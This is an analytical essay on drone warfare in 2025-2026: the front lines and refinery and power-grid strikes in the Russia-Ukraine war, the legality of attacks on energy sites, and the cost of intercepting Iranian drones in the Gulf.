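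Six months later, they haven't led to a breakthrough. Ukraine was still counterattacking around Borova on September 1, and some Russian military bloggers admitted it had made important local gains. ISW also reported Ukrainian offensives near Lyman and Oleksandrivka in August, and counted at least 130 square kilometers retaken along the whole front that month. In October, Russia lost ground everywhere except in Sumy and Zaporizhzhia oblasts. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reports that ISW concluded Russia no longer had the initiative across the theater.

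Armor has not generally returned to the front, though. In August, the Ukrainian brigade commander Denys Perch still preferred to leave his armored vehicles parked. Most of the ground that changed hands in the fall did so in small pieces. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) found that Ukraine made no gains in the last week of November, and thinks it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has culminated, meaning that it has run out of strength. The spring counterattacks therefore seem to have helped stop Russia without enabling Ukraine to advance quickly.

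### Do drones favor the defender?

The simplest argument that drones favor the defense is that drones detect movement best, and an attacker has to move while a defender can wait in a cellar. CSIS largely agrees that drones favor the defense. It says the war in Ukraine "heavily favors the defender" and estimates that in the first half of 2026, when Russia was mostly the attacker, Russia lost nearly eight soldiers for each Ukrainian soldier lost.

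Small Wars Journal's *Drones Are Game-Changing, But They Are Not the Answer* (2025) argues that drones can't win a land war alone, because winning requires taking ground, holding it and clearing out whoever is hiding there. A flying drone can destroy a tank in a village, but it can't stay to keep the enemy from coming back. Soldiers have to do that, and they must cross the kill zone first. The article says drones on both sides have frozen the front and prolonged the war.

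But defenders sheltering in cellars still have to get food, replace their wounded and fly their own drones, and each of these tasks exposes them. Russia's gains in 2025 came largely from making these tasks too dangerous. The casualty ratio also reflects how Russia fights. CSIS describes Russian commanders sending poorly trained soldiers forward to draw fire so that others can find the Ukrainian positions. An army that attacked more carefully would presumably lose fewer people to the same drones.

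Drones can create an opening for ground troops. The *Small Wars Journal* article said in August 2025 that Ukraine's drones had not given its land forces any opportunity, but six months later Ukrainian armored vehicles were driving through the sector near Oleksandrivka that drones had opened for them. The article's main point is still right, because soldiers were needed to go in and hold the ground.

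Overall, the defender seems to have an advantage, but its size varies. It is largest when the attacker's drones are no better than the defender's, and it shrinks when the defender's supplies or drone crews are disrupted.

### Do drones only expose poor maneuver?

Some officers think drones get too much credit. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) compares them to medieval cavalry. Historians used to say that knights dominated Europe because the stirrup made them superior. Salinas and LeVay follow later historians, who say that knights dominated because the Roman state had collapsed and nobody could pay and train the disciplined infantry that could stop them. The knights lost when the Swiss produced such infantry again.

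On this view, Russia is the bad infantry. Its army failed outside Kyiv in 2022, before small drones were widespread, because its infantry, armor, artillery and aircraft didn't work together. It never won control of the air, and it then settled into fixed positions, which are ideal targets for drones. A better army would keep moving, bomb the launch sites and overrun the drone crews before they could do much harm.

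This argument has some merit, because drone crews need launch sites and shelters, and Russia's attacks became less effective after Ukraine began hunting its crews. Neither air force can operate freely over the front, so neither side has been able to test what a modern air force would do to the crews. Salinas and LeVay also point out that no two large armies with drones have yet met in the open before either could dig in. Such a battle might look very different from the one in Donetsk Oblast.

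In 2022, the Russian army had all the faults that Salinas and LeVay describe, but it still seized roughly 115,000 square kilometers in less than five weeks, more than 20 times what it took in all of 2025. Ukraine had hardly defended some of that ground, so poor maneuver may still account for part of the later slowdown. But it can't by itself explain why the army became so much slower, since mines, trenches and drones all arrived in quantity after those first weeks.

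Overrunning the drone crews is also hard. Many FPV crews work kilometers behind the front, and the operators of some Ukrainian mid-range drones can be anywhere in the country, so the attacker's vehicles would have to survive a long drive to reach them. Bombing a crew in a basement requires finding it first. A strong air force would help a great deal, especially against depots and larger launchers, but it's uncertain how many small teams it could find in time.

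Salinas and LeVay acknowledge that the question is not settled, and a year earlier they had described drones as part of a military revolution. They also concede that Western analysts, themselves included, may have judged Russia too quickly by standards that prize fast maneuver and low casualties. Their argument will be hard to confirm or refute until a better-trained army with air superiority attacks through a dense drone defense.

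### Does control of the low airspace decide it?

The Institute for the Study of War has argued since 2023 that an attacker can restore movement by briefly suppressing the enemy's drones, artillery and sensors in one place. The attacker's troops advance inside this protected area, which has to move forward with them. If so, drones would favor whichever side controls the air up to a few hundred meters above the battlefield, whether it is attacking or defending.

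The fighting of the last two years suggests that drones help whichever side has the stronger drone force, whether it is attacking or defending. Russia advanced faster in 2025, while its drone units had the upper hand around Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole. Ukraine began to retake ground in 2026, after it had killed many of those crews and shot down more of their drones. Russia's faster advance would be hard to explain if drones always favored the defender, and Ukraine's gains would be hard to explain if drones mattered little.

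The argument can easily become circular, however, because an analyst who sees an attack succeed may conclude that the attacker must have controlled the low airspace. A real test would measure control separately, for instance by counting how many drones each side flies over a sector and how many survive, and then check whether that predicts who advances. Little public data of this kind exists. A Ukrainian official said in April 2026 that Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for each Russian one, but that ratio is for the whole front, and Russia still had more drones in some of the places where it attacked.

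A small advantage in numbers would probably not be enough for an armored attack anyway. Suppose 12 vehicles attack a sector where the defender can launch 200 drones that day, and a fifth of the drones that fly hit a vehicle:

hits = 200 × share of drones not suppressed × 0.2

| Share of enemy drones suppressed | Hits on the 12 vehicles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 75% | 10 |
| 90% | 4 |
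| 95% | 2 |

Some drones would hit the same vehicle, and not every hit would destroy its target. Even so, suppressing half of the drones leaves more than enough to stop the attack. The attacker has to suppress about nine in ten before most of his vehicles are likely to get through. Outnumbering the enemy by 30 percent isn't nearly enough to do that, which is one reason to think Ukraine needed such a large concentration of drones near Oleksandrivka.

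An army can rarely concentrate that many drones, along with the interceptors, jammers and crews to support them, in more than a few places at once. Once the vehicles reach the far edge of the cleared area, they also come within range of Russian crews who haven't been under attack, and Ukraine has to bring its own crews and antennas forward over open ground to suppress them. If that takes weeks, as the pace of the 2026 attacks suggests, Russia can use that time to lay mines and bring in reserves before the next push.

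## Can long-range drones cripple a country's fuel and power supply?

Neither army in Ukraine can advance quickly, so each also attacks the other's economy behind the front. Ukraine sends long-range drones against Russian oil refineries, and Russia attacks Ukraine's power grid with drones and missiles. Both campaigns have caused serious shortages. How long they last depends on whether the attacker can damage plants faster than the defender repairs them.

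### Russia's refineries in November 2026

Russia has 35 major refineries and can process an estimated 930,000 tonnes of crude oil a day. It was processing a little over 700,000 tonnes a day at the end of October, and about 400,000 by November 18, after 20 days of almost daily drone attacks.

Many outlets have repeated these numbers, but they come from one Reuters report based on two unnamed industry sources. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* carries that report in full, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone Campaign Slashes Russian Oil Refining by 45%* relays it, so neither independently confirms the numbers. Russia keeps much of its industry data secret, so any estimate is hard to check.

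Bloomberg also reported that Russian oil refining had fallen to its lowest level in more than 20 years, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low*. An unsigned Ukrainian summary, h.ua's *Переробка нафти в Росії впала до найнижчого рівня за понад 20 років* (2026), probably draws on the same report. It gives a figure of 2.6 to 2.7 million barrels a day for November 23, or roughly 355,000 to 370,000 tonnes.

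| Date (2026) | Refineries affected since late October | Their share of Russian capacity | Crude processed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30 | campaign resumes | – | over 700,000 t |
| November 10 | 9 | about 30% | not reported |
| November 18 | 15 | 54% | about 400,000 t |
| November 23 to 30 | 16 to 18 | about 60% | 355,000 to 370,000 t |

The last row combines several counts. The 60 percent comes from Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), which lists 17 refineries for the month.

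The share of refining capacity hit is larger than the share of output lost because it includes a refinery's full capacity even if a drone damages one part and the rest keeps running. On November 18, the affected refineries had a capacity of about 500,000 tonnes a day, but national output had fallen by only about 300,000. The refineries also hadn't been running at full capacity before the attacks. At the national average of 75 percent, they would have been processing about 375,000 tonnes a day.

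News reports often confuse the total capacity of the refineries that drones hit with the capacity the drones knocked out. Meduza ran the headline *Reuters: Ukraine has knocked out 30% of Russia’s oil refining capacity* (2026), but Reuters had found only that drones had hit plants with about 30 percent of that capacity.

### A small national shortage and many empty stations

Russia produced 2.5 million tonnes of gasoline in November, down from 3.4 million in October, according to Meduza's *Russia’s gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026), which draws partly on Reuters. November demand usually doesn't exceed 3.1 million tonnes, so production was up to 600,000 tonnes short. Russia imported 370,000 tonnes of fuel by sea, mostly gasoline, and another 130,000 from Belarus. If all of these imports were gasoline, the remaining gap was only about 100,000 tonnes, or 3 percent of demand.

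Drivers had a much worse month than that figure suggests. The share of filling stations with gasoline fell from 90 percent on November 10 to 49 percent on November 29, according to an app that collects drivers' reports. Drivers may be more likely to report stations that have run out, but that was presumably also true on November 10, so the decline is probably real.

A monthly total can easily hide such a shortage. Refining was much lower in late November than at the start of the month, and imported gasoline doesn't help a distant region until it arrives by train. Drivers who expect a shortage also fill their tanks early, which empties stations faster.

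### What happened when the attacks eased

On October 11, President Trump announced an "energy ceasefire". Neither Russia nor Ukraine acknowledged agreeing to it, and attacks continued, but Ukraine eased its strikes for about two weeks. The reduction makes October a rough test of how fast Russia can recover.

Reuters' sources said on November 18 that refining had averaged more than 500,000 tonnes a day so far that month, 5 to 10 percent below September and October levels. Those two months must therefore have averaged around 550,000 tonnes or somewhat more, far below the 700,000 of late October. If October averaged 550,000 and output rose steadily from October 11 to reach 710,000 on October 30, the rise would have started at about 475,000, and the refineries would have regained 235,000 tonnes a day in less than three weeks. They lost about 300,000 tonnes a day over the following three weeks.

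Refineries often finish planned maintenance in the fall, so repairs may not explain the whole recovery. Still, the recovery suggests that much of the damage from the summer and early fall could be fixed within weeks. In an August debate in Meduza, two economists disagreed about how much refining capacity Russia had left.

### Damage against repair

A simple formula shows what an attacker has to do to keep a plant idle:

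idle share = repair time ÷ (repair time + running time between hits)

| Running time between hits | Repair time | Idle share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days | 33% |
| 60 days | 10 days | 14% |
| 20 days | 30 days | 60% |
| 20 days | 10 days | 33% |

A defender who repairs damage three times as fast can withstand having only a third as much time between each repair and the next attack. This is why both sides in Ukraine value spare parts so highly, and why a strike campaign loses much of its effect if it stops for a few weeks.

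Refinery output on November 18 was about 43 percent below its late-October level. If repairs take 30 days, Ukraine would have to damage each plant again about 40 days after it restarts to keep output that low. Its attacks have been far more frequent, at about one every four days for each refinery. According to h.ua, drones attacked at least 18 refineries more than 110 times in less than four weeks.

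Those attacks can't simply go into the formula, because many did little damage and some hit plants that were already idle. Some refineries kept running at a lower rate or restarted quickly. There are no good public figures on repair times. The formula also assumes that every repair takes equally long, but repairs tend to slow down once the defender runs out of spare parts.

### Ukraine's power grid

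Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity before the 2022 invasion. In mid-January 2026, demand reached 18 GW, but the system could supply only about 11 GW, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy System Resilience*. Some areas, including Kyiv, lost power for 17 hours or more a day.

*Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* reports that Ukraine had returned 17.6 GW to service before that winter's heating season, but strikes over the winter left less than 10 GW. By spring the shortfall was only 1 GW when Russia wasn't attacking. Longer days had reduced demand and increased solar output, so the smaller shortfall doesn't mean Ukraine had rebuilt its power stations.

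Russia resumed heavy attacks well before this winter. President Zelensky counted 76 strikes on electricity, oil and gas facilities in the week after Trump announced his ceasefire, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. Kyiv's mayor said the city's generating capacity had been "destroyed" despite repairs since last winter.

*Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that most of Ukraine had scheduled outages around the clock in early December. Experts cited by LB.ua on December 7 forecast a winter shortfall of 2.57 to 6 GW. With that shortfall, Ukraine could meet 67 to 86 percent of demand if it reaches 18 GW again. That would be better than in January, but a cold winter or more heavy attacks could change the forecast. The IEA also warns of significant risks this winter (*Ukraine's energy system faces significant risks this winter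 as Russian threat evolves*, 2026), and the Russian trade site Pronedra notes that the agency has given no probability for a nationwide blackout.

Ukraine could import up to 2 GW from the European Union last winter. High prices and Ukraine's own price caps now make it hard to import that much.

### Cutting regions off from each other

Vitalii Zaichenko of Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's high-voltage grid, said in October that Russia had previously struck substations and power stations but was now attacking transmission lines directly. LB.ua reports that Russia has been concentrating its strikes on individual regions, which makes it harder to send them power from elsewhere.

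Damage to the connections between regions can cause outages in one of them even if the country as a whole has enough electricity. Suppose one region generates 5 GW and needs 3, while its neighbor generates 2 GW and needs 4. Together they have exactly enough. If damage limits the connection between them to 1 GW, the second region is short by 1 GW, while the first has 1 GW it can't deliver. National figures therefore understate how bad outages can be in the worst-hit places.

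### What drones did and what missiles did

Ukraine's Energy Ministry says Russia attacked the energy system 4,500 times in 2025, using 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. That is about 4,200 drones a month, close to the number Russia launched at all targets in a typical month last winter. The ministry probably counted every drone in any wave that included energy targets, so its figure is a poor guide to how many were aimed at the grid.

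Still, a rough estimate shows why Russia uses both weapons. If 15 percent of those drones hit something and each carried a 50-kilogram warhead, they delivered about 375 tonnes of explosive. If half of the missiles got through with 450 kilograms each, they delivered about 405 tonnes. The missiles would have delivered slightly more explosive from a small fraction as many launches, while the drones would have made more than eight times as many hits.

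Ukraine's energy sites need different protection against drones and missiles. The IEA describes sandbags and barriers to protect against debris, and concrete and electronic countermeasures to protect against direct drone hits. In tests, these measures reduced damage from indirect hits by about half. For missiles, the IEA describes underground or heavily reinforced sites, but Ukraine has built few of them because adding them to existing plants is slow and expensive.

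Nobody has published a breakdown of the lost gigawatts by type of weapon. Blaming the blackouts on drones alone would be wrong, especially in Kyiv, since Zaichenko mentioned both drones and ballistic missiles when he explained why repairs had become harder.

### Why some equipment is so hard to replace

Crews can often repair a broken line or reroute power around it within hours or days. Ukraine's government says crews restored power to nearly 15 million customers in November, according to h.ua, though that total must include many who lost power more than once.

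Large transformers and turbines are hard to replace. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and one made for another country's grid may not fit. The IEA says much of the equipment donated to Ukraine needed extra engineering work before crews could install it. Two large transformers from Lithuania were an exception, because both countries inherited the same Soviet voltage levels. Repairs after each attack also use up part of a shrinking world stock of Soviet-type parts. Kyiv's heat and power plants date from the 1970s and 1980s, and spare parts for them are running low.

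Ukraine's energy minister says Russia also strikes repair crews while they work, and the IEA describes second strikes soon after the first. Even a crew that isn't hit may lose hours to air-raid alerts. Such attacks lengthen the repair time in the formula, which raises the idle share without further damage to the plant.

The World Bank estimated that urgent repairs would cost $4.9 billion in 2026. Olena Pavlenko, who heads the Ukrainian energy think tank DiXi Group, expects $6 billion to $7 billion. At $35,000 to $80,000 each, 50,000 Shaheds would cost $1.75 billion to $4 billion. The repair figures also include missile damage, so comparing them with the price of the drones may overstate the drones' cost-effectiveness.

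### Smaller power plants

Ukraine's main long-term response is to spread its power generation over many small sites. The IEA argues that small gas plants and wind turbines are harder and more expensive for Russia to attack than a few big power stations. Ukrainians have installed about 1.5 GW of rooftop solar panels since the invasion began, and the power company DTEK opened a battery system at six sites in 2025.

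Batteries, solar panels and small power plants help hospitals and waterworks more than they help Ukraine as a whole. DTEK's batteries hold 400 megawatt-hours, which can power 600,000 homes for two hours but would cover last January's 7-gigawatt shortfall for less than four minutes. Solar panels produce little on a winter day. Pavlenko doesn't expect small plants to meet Kyiv's needs this winter.

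Three nuclear power stations still supply more than 55 percent of Ukraine's electricity. The IEA notes that Russia can't target them as it does other power stations, which is one reason the grid has not collapsed. But they need working grid connections to deliver their power.

Russia has begun preparing for similar problems at home. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*, reports that Russia's energy minister listed mobile generators and stockpiled equipment as preparations. According to a draft decree from his ministry, damage from "acts of unlawful interference or sabotage" directly affects the output of electricity and heat.

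### Does the Russian army run short of fuel?

Russia's shortage has been mainly of gasoline, while most military trucks and armored vehicles run on diesel. Russia was still exporting diesel in November, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Reuters: Ukrainian drone strikes disrupt 30% of Russia's oil refining capacity*, so it could divert some of those exports to its army.

The army also needs little fuel compared with even the reduced output. The two American corps in the 1991 Gulf War used about 17 million liters a day (roughly 14,000 tonnes). If Russian refineries turn 30 percent of their crude into diesel, they still made about 108,000 tonnes a day at the late-November rate. A Russian force that burned as much as those two corps would need 13 percent of that. The real share is unknown, but refining would have to fall much further before the army went without fuel.

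Fuel can still run short at the front if trucks and trains can't deliver it, but such shortages result mostly from attacks on roads and railways.

Attacks on fuel have affected an army in two cases. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it destroyed the country's refineries and large storage sites and cut off imports by sea. The IEA says the resulting shortage complicated Ukrainian military logistics. Ukraine had almost no reserves, but the government deregulated the market, and private suppliers brought in fuel to fill the gaps.

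In 1944, Allied bombers repeatedly attacked Germany's synthetic fuel plants. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the plants' output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, which grounded much of the German air force. German crews kept repairing the plants, so the Allies had to keep bombing them. They attacked the largest plant, at Leuna, 22 times and dropped about 18,000 tons of bombs on it. Ukraine would need more than a quarter of a million FP-1 drones to deliver that weight, though drones are far more accurate than the bombers were.

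Russia is much better off than Germany was, because it has its own crude oil and can import gasoline. In October it brought in a record 390,000 tonnes by sea from Morocco, Turkey, India and Egypt.

### Money and air defenses

Lost exports may hurt Russia's war effort more than lost fuel does. Moscow has restricted exports of gasoline and jet fuel to keep more at home. It can sell the crude that its refineries can't process, so it loses only the extra it would have earned by refining it. But Ukrainian strikes on ports have limited how much Russia can ship. There are no good estimates of how much less money this leaves for the war.

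Refineries also need protection, and an air defense system guarding one can't be used elsewhere. Task & Purpose reports that Russia pulled air defenses back from the front. If so, that would explain part of Ukraine's success against trucks and bridges in the south. This diversion of air defenses may be the campaign's biggest military effect so far, but nobody has published a count of the systems Russia moved. Ukraine also destroyed many air defenses near the front, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from Russia moving others away.

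### Do blackouts weaken Ukraine's army?

Ukraine's railways, repair shops and weapons factories use electricity, and they compete with homes and hospitals for generators and diesel. Blackouts must therefore hamper the army somewhat, but the effect on the fighting is hard to see. Ukrainian households had 1,951 hours of outages in 2025, more than a fifth of the year, and then a terrible January in 2026. Ukraine still retook ground that spring and greatly increased its drone attacks.

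Ukraine might have done even better with a working grid. Its arms makers often have backup power at their sites, and electricity that factories use isn't available to apartment buildings. Civilians on both sides therefore bear much of the damage, Ukrainians through blackouts and Russians through lines for gasoline.

### Political will

There is little sign that either campaign has changed a government's war aims. Russia had a fuel crisis in the summer, with rationing in 59 regions by August, according to Meduza. But on September 23, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov again rejected a Ukrainian proposal to stop the fighting along the current front line (Popova, 2026, *The winter war*). Ukraine didn't give in to Russia's demands after last winter either.

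The October pause is weak evidence for the other side of the argument. Ukraine held back for two weeks, and a mutual halt to energy strikes would benefit both countries. But Ukraine may have done so mainly to please Trump, and it resumed its attacks when Russia continued its own.

Public opinion can also change without an announced change in policy. Zelensky and Kyiv's mayor have been quarreling openly about the city's preparations for winter, so some of the anger over blackouts already falls on Ukrainian officials. The city's water company warns that Kyiv would face an epidemic within three days of losing sewage service. Neither side has had to govern a capital in that condition, so the effect of a longer or more complete failure is uncertain.

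### When is an energy site a lawful target?

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which permits attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A power station that supplies both a tank factory and a city can meet this test, but a station doesn't qualify just because the army uses some of its electricity.

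Even if a site qualifies as a military target, the attacker must take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Many lawyers would count the foreseeable effects on heating, water and hospitals as part of the harm from attacking a power station. Nuclear power stations, dams and drinking-water installations have additional protection. Repair crews are civilians, so deliberately attacking them is illegal.

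The International Criminal Court issued four arrest warrants in 2024 over Russian strikes on Ukraine's grid between October 2022 and March 2023. The March warrants are for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded the Black Sea Fleet. The June warrants are for former defense minister Sergei Shoigu and General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that some of the sites were civilian. For any that might have been military objectives, they found that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. A warrant requires less proof than a conviction. These four concern missile strikes in the first winter of the campaign, before Russia used drones on today's scale. A UN commission of inquiry has also accused Russia of crimes against humanity over its attacks on energy sites, according to h.ua.

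Russia says its strikes hit energy facilities that support Ukraine's army and arms industry, and often calls them retaliation for Ukrainian attacks. Ukraine likewise calls its refinery strikes a response to Russian attacks on civilian and energy facilities. Retaliation doesn't make an attack on civilian objects lawful, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans such reprisals.

Ukraine has a better argument, which is that refineries produce fuel for the Russian army. Its argument that oil revenue also pays for the war is more controversial. The United States accepts that some industries that sustain a war are lawful targets, but many other governments and lawyers require a closer link to the fighting.

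The legality of an attack depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a refinery strike doesn't become illegal because the army turned out to have enough diesel. But after months of attacks, both sides know more about who runs short of fuel and power. If a government knows that the enemy's army will get fuel or electricity first, it will find it harder to cite military advantage as a justification for another winter of civilian shortages.

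## Can defenders afford to shoot down cheap drones?

Refineries, power stations and air bases depend on air defenses, and a defender can easily spend far more to stop a drone than the attacker spent to build it. Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 are the best test of whether this cost gap matters, because those states are rich and had bought some of the most expensive air defenses in the world.

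### Iran's campaign against the Gulf states

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran began firing missiles and drones the same day at Israel, American bases and all six Arab Gulf monarchies. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 1,422 drones and 246 missiles detected over the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from March 1 to 8. These made up 55 percent of all recorded strikes in the region, including weapons that defenders shot down. Drones accounted for 71 percent of the regional total and about 85 percent of the attacks on the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Iran used mostly missiles against Qatar, which hosts a large American air base.

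The CSIS count almost certainly includes February 28 as well. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* reports that the UAE detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones that day. If the CSIS count left that day out, adding those missiles would bring it to 383 by March 8, but the Emirati Defense Ministry's total was only 319 by March 16.

The ministry's running totals show how the drone attacks on the UAE developed:

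| Period (2026) | Drones | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 to March 1 | 541 | 271 |
| March 2 to 8 | 881 | 126 |
| March 9 to 16 | 205 | 26 |
| March 17 to April 1 | 385 | 24 |
| April 2 to 9 | 244 | 31 |
| April 10 to May 10 | 9 | less than 1 |

The averages are approximate because some of these totals count drones detected and others count drones engaged. Still, the attacks clearly fell by about 90 percent within two weeks and then stayed level for a month. Iran's president apologized to neighboring countries on March 7 and promised to stop the strikes unless attacks on Iran came from their territory, but they continued. The strikes nearly stopped after a ceasefire on April 8.

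The ceasefire soon broke down. In early July the United States bombed Iran after attacks on tankers, and Iran said it had fired missiles and drones at American sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, according to Reuters' *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes* (2026). On July 27, two days after the United States suspended a two-week air campaign, Saudi Arabia shot down drones aimed at oil sites. It said an Iran-backed militia had launched them from Iraq (Abdallah, Elwelly and Abouhassira, *Drones attack Iran's neighbours as Tehran appears to test Trump's latest pause*, 2026). The UAE shot down another Iranian drone on August 31. In early December the war was still unresolved, but it had become mainly a contest over shipping. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* describes an American blockade and Iranian claims that tankers were striking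 mines.

### What got through

By the end of March 1, the UAE had shot down 506 of the 541 drones it had detected. Some of the other 35 fell into the sea. It also shot down 152 of 165 ballistic missiles, and the rest apparently fell into the sea. Drones therefore got through more often than missiles, though only about 6 percent of the drones escaped interception. Later results are less clear because the UAE became more reluctant to publish its interception rates, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026).

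A few of the drones that got through did serious damage. One hit an American operations center in Kuwait and killed six soldiers, the deadliest strike on American troops in the war. Two hit the US embassy in Riyadh. In the UAE, drones hit Dubai's airport and several oil sites. A fire at the Ruwais industrial complex there made Abu Dhabi's state oil company shut a refinery that can process 922,000 barrels a day. In Jordan, Iran damaged an AN/TPY-2 radar, which guides THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude. Early reports attributed that hit to drones.

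Successful interceptions also did harm, because burning debris fell on ports and apartment blocks. In the crowded sky, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, and replacing even one would cost more than all 541 drones.

The Gulf states had built their defenses mainly against ballistic missiles, which fly high and are easy to detect on radar. A Shahed can approach tens of meters above the ground. Even though radar waves bend slightly around the Earth, a radar on a 10-meter mast can't detect a drone flying at 30 meters until it is about 36 kilometers away. A propeller-driven Shahed covers that distance in 12 minutes. *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (Neuman and Lonsdorf, 2026) quotes Thomas Karako, a missile defense specialist at CSIS, as saying that the drones aren't necessarily hard to kill "once you see them".

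In 2024 and 2025, Israel and its allies stopped hundreds of Shahed drones, and none reached its target. That success may have made the problem look easier than it was, because the drones had to fly for up to ten hours, which gave fighter pilots plenty of time to find them. The Gulf states are much closer to Iran, so their defenders have less time.

### Grieco's estimate

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the weapon cost the attacker. The most widely quoted estimate for the Gulf comes from Kelly Grieco, an air power specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. She posted it on X after the first two days of attacks, and Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* reprints her calculation:

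- Iran's drones: 541 × $20,000 to $50,000 = $11 million to $27 million
- The UAE's defense against them: 506 × $500,000 to $1.5 million = $253 million to $759 million

Grieco concluded that the UAE spent roughly $20 to $28 intercepting drones for every dollar Iran spent on them. That range comes from dividing the low estimate for the UAE by the low estimate for Iran, and the high estimate by the high one. Her assumptions allow a wider range, from about $9 if the drones were expensive and the interceptions cheap to about $70 if the reverse was true.

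Grieco's most important assumption is the average cost of shooting down a drone, but she doesn't explain in her thread where that figure comes from. A Patriot interceptor costs $4 million or more, so her average implies that the UAE used something cheaper against most drones.

Missile Matters' *Why Cheap Drones Destroy Expensive Things* argues that aircraft shot down most of the drones in the Gulf, and that most fighters seem to have used APKWS, a guided rocket that costs about $30,000. An F-15E costs up to $30,000 an hour to fly. At that rate, a two-hour patrol that shoots down one drone with one rocket costs $90,000, or 2.6 times the price of a $35,000 Shahed. If the patrol shoots down three, the cost per drone falls to $50,000. With a Sidewinder air-to-air missile, which costs $400,000 to $500,000, a single kill costs about half a million dollars.

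Emirati pilots may have relied more on air-to-air missiles. *In the Skies over the Gulf* (2026), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, also reports that aircraft stopped most of the drones, but it describes Emirati F-16s and Mirages firing these missiles. The UAE called a Bloomberg calculation that compared Shaheds with Patriots "inaccurate".

Grieco's average could be right even if aircraft shot down most of the drones. Suppose stopping a drone costs $90,000 with aircraft and $4 million with a single Patriot. The average reaches $500,000 if Patriots stop about one drone in ten, and $1.5 million if they stop a little over one in three. A few Patriots therefore account for most of the bill, and the UAE hasn't said how many it fired at drones.

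Drones also accounted for less of the total cost than the ratio suggests. Grieco estimated that the UAE's whole defense cost $1.45 billion to $2.28 billion over the two days. Most of that went on shooting down ballistic missiles, because she assumed two Patriots for each one. Drones were three quarters of the weapons Iran fired at the UAE but accounted for between a sixth and a third of the estimated cost.

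### What the ratio leaves out

A defender should compare the price of an interceptor with the damage it prevents, which may be much greater than the price of the drone. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says an AN/TPY-2 radar can cost more than $1 billion. A $4 million Patriot interceptor is worth firing if it lowers the chance of losing that radar by more than 0.4 percentage points, but it is wasted on a drone that would crash in the desert. Israel often saves interceptors by letting weapons fall on open ground, but that requires knowing where they will land, and a Shahed can change course.

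Some of what the UAE was protecting is hard to price. Its economy depends on foreigners believing that Dubai is safe, and an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense thought Iran was deliberately attacking that reputation. The Gulf states also get much of their drinking water from desalination plants. Semafor warned that attacks on desalination or power plants could make the region effectively uninhabitable.

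The two sides' budgets also differ greatly. The UAE has an economy of about $500 billion and, according to Semafor, spends more than 5 percent of it on defense, or at least $25 billion a year. The drone defense in Grieco's estimate would be 1 to 3 percent of that, while Iran has had to fund its weapons under years of sanctions. But if defending against both drones and missiles cost $1 billion a day, the UAE would spend that $25 billion in 25 days.

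Monika Marks, an assistant professor at New York University Abu Dhabi, made a different objection in AGBI's *UAE spent $1bn a day downing missiles and drones, analysts say* (2026). She said the UAE had already paid for the interceptors, which it bought for exactly this purpose, so the attacks didn't require new money at once. That is true, but the UAE still has to replace the interceptors it fired if it wants to be as well protected next time.

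The ratio also leaves out drones and launchers bombed on the ground, which cost Iran money but use up no interceptors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on March 13 that Iran's drone attacks had fallen 95 percent, and the Pentagon credited strikes on launchers and factories. But Grieco thought Iran might have chosen to fire less. CSIS likewise describes an opening shock followed by a slower pace that Iran could sustain.

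The Emirati totals, a steady 24 to 31 drones a day for a month, could mean either that Iran was rationing its stock or that it was launching as many as it could under constant bombing. Both were probably true to some extent. Bombing launchers also costs money, so a full accounting would add the cost of the bombs and flying hours to the defender's side and the cost of the drones destroyed on the ground to Iran's.

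### Running out of interceptors

Money can't buy an interceptor that no factory has built yet. How long a defense lasts depends on its stock:

days of defense = interceptors held ÷ (drones per day × interceptors per drone)

The table assumes that the defender has 1,000 interceptors and fires two at each drone. The first three rows use attack rates that the UAE faced in March.

| Drones per day left to the interceptors | Days until the stock runs out |
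|---|---|
| 271 | less than 2 |
| 126 | 4 |
| 26 | 19 |
| 5, because aircraft and guns stop the rest | 100 |

New production hardly changes these results. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025 for all its customers, or fewer than two a day. Against 26 drones a day, receiving all of them would make the stock of 1,000 last less than a day longer. ORF Middle East says each interceptor takes more than two years to build. Lockheed plans to make 2,000 a year, but Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, give the target date as 2027, ORF gives 2030, and Grieco told AGBI that the increase would take seven years.

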